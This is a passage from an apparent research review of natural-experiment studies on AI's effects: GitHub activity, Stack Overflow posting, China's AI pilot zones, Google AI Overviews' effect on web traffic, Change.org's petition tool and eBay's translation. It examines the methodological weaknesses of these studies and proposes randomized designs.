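| Projects | 1,097.8 | 1,657.1 (342.5) | 204.7 (133.9) |
| Developer accounts | 527.4 | 578.9 (109.4) | 51.7 (45.9) |

The ordinary estimates imply that ChatGPT more than doubled the number of developer accounts, which is not believable. Synthetic DiD removes most of that effect, but the estimated effect of ChatGPT on pushes is still an increase of 87% of the baseline average. If that average applies to countries with access, and the share of developers using ChatGPT was 40 percentage points higher there, each additional user would have had to more than triple their pushes. In the randomized trials of Copilot, completed pull requests increased by about 26%.

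The results for individual programming languages raise the same doubt. The synthetic DiD estimate is 1.7 more Rust developers per 100,000 people, on a baseline of 0.4. Rust was becoming more popular anyway, and wealthier countries with more programmers would gain more Rust developers per person. Weighting the comparison countries to match past trends does not fully solve this problem if growth accelerates in the wealthier countries.

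The countries without access, which included China, Russia and Iran, were unusual in other ways. Russia, for example, invaded Ukraine only three quarters before ChatGPT's release. The study covers few quarters, which makes it hard to separate the effects of such shocks from those of ChatGPT. Its text describes 11 quarters before the release and two after, ending in early 2023, although the number of observations implies 16 quarters in total. ChatGPT was available for only one month of the first treated quarter.

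Researchers at a conference objected that people in the comparison countries could use VPNs to get around the restrictions. In an interview published by GitHub (2024), Alexander Quispe replied that the restrictions still slowed adoption. If so, access through VPNs alone would make the estimate too small. But a VPN can also change where a developer appears to be. If GitHub infers location from internet addresses, it may place a programmer in Tehran who stays connected to a Dutch VPN server all day in the Netherlands. This moves the programmer's work from the comparison group to the treated group, which makes the estimate too large.

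### Stack Overflow and its comparison sites

In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) studied the narrower question of whether ChatGPT reduced the number of programming questions and answers that people post in public. They compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites. Two are programming sites in Russian and Chinese, and ChatGPT was not officially available in Russia or China. The other two cover university and research mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT was bad at then.

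In the six months after ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow had on average 15% fewer posts than expected from the comparison sites. The gap grew as more people used ChatGPT and reached about 25% by late April 2023. For questions alone, the average gap was 10% and not statistically significant at the 5% level.

Leaked access to ChatGPT would make the estimated fall in Stack Overflow posts too small, and movement from Stack Overflow to the comparison sites would make it too large. Suppose posts on every site would have stayed at 100 without ChatGPT, and posts on Stack Overflow fall to 75, a true fall of 25%. If Russian programmers also use ChatGPT and posts on the comparison sites fall to 95, the estimated fall is 1 − 75/95 = 21%. If some people instead leave Stack Overflow for the comparison sites and posts there rise to 105, the estimate is 1 − 75/105 = 29%.

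Even a few people moving from Stack Overflow to its Russian version could affect the comparison. Stack Overflow has had about 64 times as many posts. If the ratio is the same for weekly posts, moving 0.1% of Stack Overflow's posts to the Russian site would raise activity there by about 6%. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call the 25% a lower bound because ChatGPT probably affected the comparison sites too. That argument accounts for people getting around restrictions on ChatGPT, but not for people moving between sites. However, the result holds when they leave out the Russian and Chinese sites, and programmers are unlikely to take their questions to a mathematics forum.

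Stack Overflow is still the only treated site, and a placebo test that reassigns treatment among five sites cannot give a p-value below 20%. The result is more convincing because posts on Stack Overflow fell more for programming languages with more public code, which ChatGPT had more material to learn from. A general loss of interest in the site would not obviously produce this pattern. A separate study by Burtch and colleagues, using a synthetic comparison group, found a fall of about 20% within 15 weeks.

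The two studies disagree about who stopped posting. Burtch and colleagues found that posting fell sharply among new users, while del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that it fell by only 8% among first-time posters and by about 22% among people with 1 to 100 earlier posts. The average number of votes per post did not change, so there is little sign that ChatGPT replaced only bad questions.

Stack Overflow's decline continued, from about 60,000 weekly posts in May 2022 to 30,000 in May 2024. The site had been losing about 7,000 weekly posts a year since 2016, but the 2024 figure was 35% below the 46,000 that this trend alone would have produced. The researchers did not extend their difference-in-differences estimate to these later months because good models had become available in Russia and China and AI had improved at mathematics, so the comparison sites could no longer be used to estimate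 what would have happened without AI.

Programmers who post less may still solve as many problems, since many probably get the same answer faster from a chatbot. But other people cannot find those private answers by searching, so public knowledge can shrink even while each user benefits.

### China's AI pilot zones

In China, the staggered rollout is a government policy. *Technological Transformation of Environmental Governance* lists the AI "pilot zones" the government approved, including Beijing in February 2019 and Shanghai that May. By November 2021 there were 18. Many researchers have used the approval dates to estimate effects of AI.

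One peer-reviewed example, *Artificial intelligence, green innovation efficiency, and public health benefits*, follows Chinese listed firms from 2011 to 2022. It scores how efficiently they carry out environmental research and how efficiently they turn it into results. After adjusting for an earlier environmental policy, it finds that zone status raised the two scores by 0.018 and 0.014, both statistically significant increases.

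The treatment here is whether a city has a zone, not whether a firm uses AI. Firms may use no AI in a city with a zone, such as Beijing, or a lot in a city without one. The estimate is therefore of the effect of the whole policy, including any subsidies or publicity that came with it.

The government began with the country's leading centers of technology, whose firms may have been pulling ahead anyway. *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025) lists many AI initiatives by Chinese cities in 2017 and 2018, so some cities already had AI policies just before the zones. Comparing cities that received zones early with those that received them later would be safer than comparing Beijing with a small industrial city. But all 18 approvals came within 33 months, which leaves little time to observe effects.

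The effects of the zones are hard to separate from those of other policies. The firm study adjusts for whether a firm's city belonged to a low-carbon program, which cities joined in 2010, 2012 and 2017. Only the last two rounds fall within the study's data, and the regression has a constant for each firm, so the adjustment can remove at most the effect of joining in those two rounds. It doesn't account for cities that joined in 2010 and tightened their environmental policies after 2019. China also had separate zones for the "innovative application" of AI, which *Applications of artificial intelligence and urban innovation performance* evaluates in a similar way. If a city belonged to both schemes, either study's estimate could include effects of the other scheme.

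*Artificial intelligence policy and urban resilience* finds, in data on 283 cities, that pilot zones improved infrastructure, ecological, social and economic resilience by similar amounts. AI might have caused all four improvements within a few years, but general investment in favored cities explains them at least as well.

Spillovers between cities could bias the estimates in either direction. Chinese cities compete for skilled workers, and an engineer or firm that moves from a comparison city to a pilot zone counts twice, as a loss for the first and a gain for the second, which makes the policy look more effective than it is. Supply chains can have the opposite effect. Zhang and Zhang, in *Research on the Supply Chain Spillover Effect of Artificial Intelligence*, find that suppliers innovate more in digital technology when their customers are in pilot zones. If those suppliers are outside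 the zones, they raise the comparison group's results and make the policy look less effective.

Estimating separate effects by distance from a zone could reveal losses in nearby cities, but suppliers and engineers may be anywhere in the country.

### Which claims survive

The best-supported claim from these comparisons is that ChatGPT reduced public posting on Stack Overflow, probably by a fifth to a quarter within six months. The estimates from Italy show that many people wanted to keep using ChatGPT, but they do not settle whether losing it made developers more or less productive. The claim that access to ChatGPT nearly doubled a country's code uploads should be rejected, because the effect is implausibly large and uploads in the comparison countries followed different trends.

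The evidence from Chinese regions shows only that firms and cities in pilot zones improved on some measures relative to those elsewhere. Researchers have not separated the effect of AI from the other advantages of the chosen cities. They also cannot add up the zones' gains to get a national gain, because some of the zones' talent may have come from other cities.

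## AI features launched in some languages and markets first

Companies also create staggered rollouts when they launch an AI feature in some markets or languages before others. People in the later markets use the same website in the same weeks, so researchers can treat them as a comparison group. Users don't choose the launch date, but the company may start where it expects the feature to do best.

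Many public records show the language of a web page but not where its readers are, so researchers often use language as a stand-in for place. This works better for German, since most of its readers live in a few neighboring countries, than for English, which has readers all over the world. If a feature launches only in the United States, many readers of English pages don't have it, and the estimated effect shrinks. Bilingual readers can also switch languages, and a comparison of English with German pages would count each switched visit twice, as a loss for one language and a gain for the other.

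### AI Overviews and Wikipedia

Google's AI Overviews puts an AI-written answer above the usual search results. Google began testing it on some American users on March 22, 2024, and launched it nationwide on May 15. It reached India, Indonesia, Japan and Brazil on August 15, and the European Union in early 2025. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) uses these dates to estimate how many visits Wikipedia lost, comparing English articles with the same articles in other languages. The estimate fell by about two-thirds between the first version of the paper and a later one.

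| | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison languages | Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Portuguese | German and French, separately |
| Outcome | Daily page views from all sources | Monthly visits from search engines |
| English articles | 52,262 | 499,927 (German), 530,873 (French) |
| Data | October 28, 2023 to August 14, 2024 | December 2023 to December 2024 |
| Start of treatment | March 22, 2024 | May 2024 |
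| Assumption about trends | Equal changes in number of views | Equal percentage changes in visits |
| Estimated effect | About −15% | −5.45% (German), −4.82% (French) |

The assumption about trends accounts for most of the difference. In the first version, English articles averaged 1,458 views a day before the rollout, about ten times as many as the same articles in the other languages. English articles then lost 242 views a day, and adjusting for the other languages reduced this to 221, or 15% of 1,458. The other articles therefore lost roughly 22 views a day each, about 14% of their traffic, compared with about 17% for English articles. This means English articles did about 3% worse than the others. When Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan applied a proportional model to the same data, they found a fall of 3.5%, so most of the 15% was a decline that the other languages shared.

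The later version uses a proportional model throughout. It also counts only visits from search engines, the visits AI Overviews would affect directly. Because the European Union got the feature so late, German and French can serve as comparison languages until the end of 2024. The first version's study period had to end on August 14, the day before the feature launched in its comparison countries.

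The treated group still includes readers without AI Overviews. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, and British and Indian readers got the feature partway through the period covered by the later version. The estimate of about 5% is therefore an average over readers with and without it.

A bigger problem is that the estimate depends on the comparison language. When Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan use Japanese as the comparison, the estimated fall is 16.5%. This implies that search visits to Japanese articles did roughly 13% better than visits to German ones (0.9455/0.8347 = 1.13), although the two comparisons use different articles. The American launch cannot easily explain this gap, and Japan's own launch in August should have narrowed it. If visits in two comparison languages can diverge by 13% within a year, a 5% difference between English and German could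 also have causes other than the American launch.

The German and French estimates are similar, which is somewhat reassuring, but both could share the same error. In the summer of 2024, Germany hosted the European football championship and Paris hosted the Olympics, which may have raised traffic in German and French. The American election in November may have raised English traffic. Averaging over half a million articles does not remove the effects of events that change traffic to many articles at once.

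Even a small amount of switching between languages could also distort the estimate. In the German sample, the average article had 4,222 monthly search visits in English before the launch and 624 in German. If 1% of the English visits moved to the German version, German traffic would rise by 6.8%. The study would then find a fall of about 7% in English, even though Wikipedia had lost no visits. Stack Overflow and its much smaller Russian site had the same imbalance. But Americans who see an AI Overview have little reason to read the German article instead, so switching probably explains little of this result. Switching would be a more serious problem for features such as automatic translation, which change which languages people can read.

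Comparing American and British readers of the same English articles between May and August 2024 would avoid most of these problems. The public data that Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan use don't include readers' countries, but Google could do this with its own records.

### The same feature in a randomized experiment

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) tested the feature on individual people. They recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer, and had them install a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. For 374 randomly chosen participants, the extension hid every AI Overview and moved the other results up. Another 396 saw Google's normal page. The extension redirected the rest to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-like search, but so many of them dropped out or bypassed the redirect that their results are only suggestive.

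In their revised results, Agarwal and Sen find that an AI Overview reduces clicks on unpaid links to other websites by 39.8% but has no clear effect on clicks on ads or on how often people search. On searches where no overview would have appeared, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected if the extension changed nothing else. Over 95% of participants in the two groups noticed no change or were unsure, so few could have changed their behavior because they knew what the experiment was testing. Spillovers are also unlikely, since hiding an overview from one person does not change what another sees.

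The 39.8% fall applies only to searches with an overview, so it is not directly comparable with the 5% for Wikipedia. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that these were about 41% of searches in the revised paper. On those searches, people clicked an average of 0.37 times with the overview and 0.62 times without it, a difference of 0.25. Across all searches, the feature therefore removed about 0.10 clicks per search (0.41 × 0.25). People who saw the normal page made 0.53 clicks per search, so they would have made about 0.63 without AI Overviews. The overall fall is about 16% (0.10/0.63).

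English Wikipedia should lose less than that, because many of its readers had no AI Overviews in 2024. If 40% of its search visits came from Americans, 90% of those came through Google, and nobody else had the feature, the expected fall would be

0.4 × 0.9 × 16% = 6%.

This is close to the later Wikipedia estimate, but the match may be partly luck. Google showed AI Overviews less often in 2024 than in 2026, which should make the Wikipedia effect smaller, while the launches outside the United States in August should make it larger. The experiment also covers all websites, and Wikipedia may be easier than most to replace with a short answer. A fair comparison would use only clicks to Wikipedia from the experiment and only American visits from Google in the Wikipedia data, both from periods when AI Overviews appeared equally often.

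The experiment is good evidence that AI Overviews reduced clicks to other websites among American desktop users in early 2026. It cannot show how websites respond to losing visitors, or how search habits change over several years. People used to reading the overview may click less after it disappears than they did before it existed, which would make the estimated reduction too small.

AI Overviews also do not hurt every website. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study that found more comments in Reddit communities after exposure to AI Overviews, which often link to Reddit. Some of Wikipedia's lost visits may therefore have gone to other sites. But links inside the overviews accounted for only about 8% of all clicks in the experiment, so they are a small source of traffic for websites overall.

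### An AI writing tool for petitions

In 2023 the petition website Change.org added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description of a cause. After 26 weeks of testing, it launched the tool fully in the United States, Britain and Canada in early October. Australia, New Zealand and India got it later. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) compared petitions from the first three countries with Australian petitions in the 11 weeks before Australians got the tool.

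The median length of petitions rose by 54 words from 110, and their reading level rose by 1.5 school grades. Petitions also became more alike. The average similarity between two petitions from the same week and country rose by 0.056 from 0.240, on a scale where 1 means identical meaning. Corpus and colleagues estimate that the tool wrote over half the petitions in the countries that had it.

The petitions did not become more successful. The share that received a comment from a supporter within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.4 to +1.3), and the share that reached ten signatures did not improve. If the tool affected only the petitions it wrote, and it wrote at least half of them, the confidence interval rules out a gain of more than about 2.7 points (1.34/0.5) in the share of those petitions that received a comment. Independent raters judged petitions written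 with access to the tool to be better written and more persuasive, so poor writing does not seem to be the reason for the lack of improvement.

The evidence that the tool changed the text of petitions is much stronger than the evidence that it changed their success. It is hard to imagine another event that would make petitions in three countries 50% longer within months, and the researchers detected widespread use of the tool. But the 2.5-point fall in success could easily come from events in Australia, the only country in the main comparison group. Australia held a national referendum in October 2023, which may have affected the petitions Australians wrote and supported. A synthetic comparison group that also draws on New Zealand and India gives similar results, but New Zealand held a general election on the same day as the referendum. With only four countries in the main analysis, a placebo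 test can't give a p-value below 25%.

People in all four countries could also use ChatGPT. Corpus and colleagues found similar levels of AI use in Australia and the other countries before the launch, so ChatGPT's availability should not bias the comparison much. But because writers could use ChatGPT anyway, the study measures the effect of adding a convenient tool to the website. Writers without any AI might have responded differently.

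### Do petitions compete for signatures?

If Australians sign American petitions about global causes, better American petitions could draw signatures away from Australian ones, and the comparison would make the tool look more effective than it is. Since the study finds no improvement, this competition would only strengthen its conclusion. If American petitions instead made Australians suspicious of all petitions, Australian results would get worse too, and the study would understate the harm.

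Corpus and colleagues think most people find petitions through friends, social media and news coverage rather than by browsing Change.org. If so, a petition about a school in Ohio and one about a road in Perth rarely compete for signatures. Signers give their postal codes, so Change.org could check how many signatures come from outside the petition's country.

Competition within a country is more likely, and it changes what the result means for an individual writer. Suppose 39% of petitions reached ten signatures before the launch, and half of all petitions now use AI. If AI raises the success rate of those petitions to 43%, but they take supporters from the rest, whose rate falls to 35%, the average stays at 39%. The study would correctly find that the tool did not make petitions more successful overall, although each writer would still do better by using it.

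Corpus and colleagues also followed people who wrote two petitions. Among those who got access to the tool between their first and second, the share that received a comment within 30 days fell from 40.5% to 35.7%. This gives no sign of a hidden benefit to individuals. But that share also fell among people who had the tool for both petitions, and people may choose a less popular cause for their second petition. The evidence that the tool made petitions fail more often is therefore weak. There is better evidence that it brought no large improvement.

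### An earlier case: translation on eBay

Economists used this kind of launch to study AI well before ChatGPT. In 2014, eBay introduced its own machine translation so that shoppers in Spanish-speaking Latin America could search American listings in Spanish. Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu (2019), in *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?*, compared American sellers' exports to those countries with their exports to other countries. They estimated that translation raised exports through eBay by 10.9%, compared with 17.5% in a working paper the year before. The gain was larger for listings with longer titles, which are harder to read in a foreign language, so a general rise in Latin American demand is a less likely explanation.

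Exports to Latin America can rise without total exports rising. Many eBay sellers have only one of each item, so a buyer in Peru may get a camera that would otherwise have gone to Germany. Suppose Americans sell 1,000 items a month to Latin America and 20,000 to the comparison countries, and translation shifts 100 sales from the comparison countries to Latin America. Sales to Latin America rise by 10% and sales to the comparison countries fall by 0.5%, so the estimated effect is 1.10/0.995 − 1, or 10.6%. That is close to the true 10% increase in exports to Latin America, but total exports have not changed.

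Latin American shoppers may also have bought less from local shops or other websites, which data on eBay exports cannot show. The study is therefore good evidence that translation helps people trade across a language barrier, but not that they buy more overall. Shoppers who switch to a seller they could not previously understand may still gain from lower prices or a wider choice.

### What a company could randomize

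Companies often have better data than researchers can get. Change.org tested its tool on some users for 26 weeks, but Corpus and colleagues had to discard that period because they could not tell who had access. If access was random, the company could directly compare users with and without the tool, although it kept changing the instructions behind the tool during the test.

A company launching a new feature could randomize the order of markets and start with several at once, which would make placebo tests more informative. Markets that share a language, such as Germany and Austria, should count as one market and get the feature together, so that fewer people move between pages with and without it. To measure competition between petitions or sellers, the company could also give access to different shares of users in different markets, as in a randomized saturation design.

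Stronach reports in *Study: Google AI Overviews slash clicks by 40%* that Google will test new controls in Britain over how it uses publishers' content before offering them worldwide. This launch could help measure the effects of AI Overviews, but simply comparing websites that opt out with those that stay in could be misleading. If one newspaper opts out, Google can still write an overview from other sources, and readers may click on neither the newspaper nor its competitors. Both groups would lose visitors, and the comparison would show no effect. Google could avoid this problem by turning off AI Overviews for randomly chosen topics and measuring visits to all the websites that cover them.
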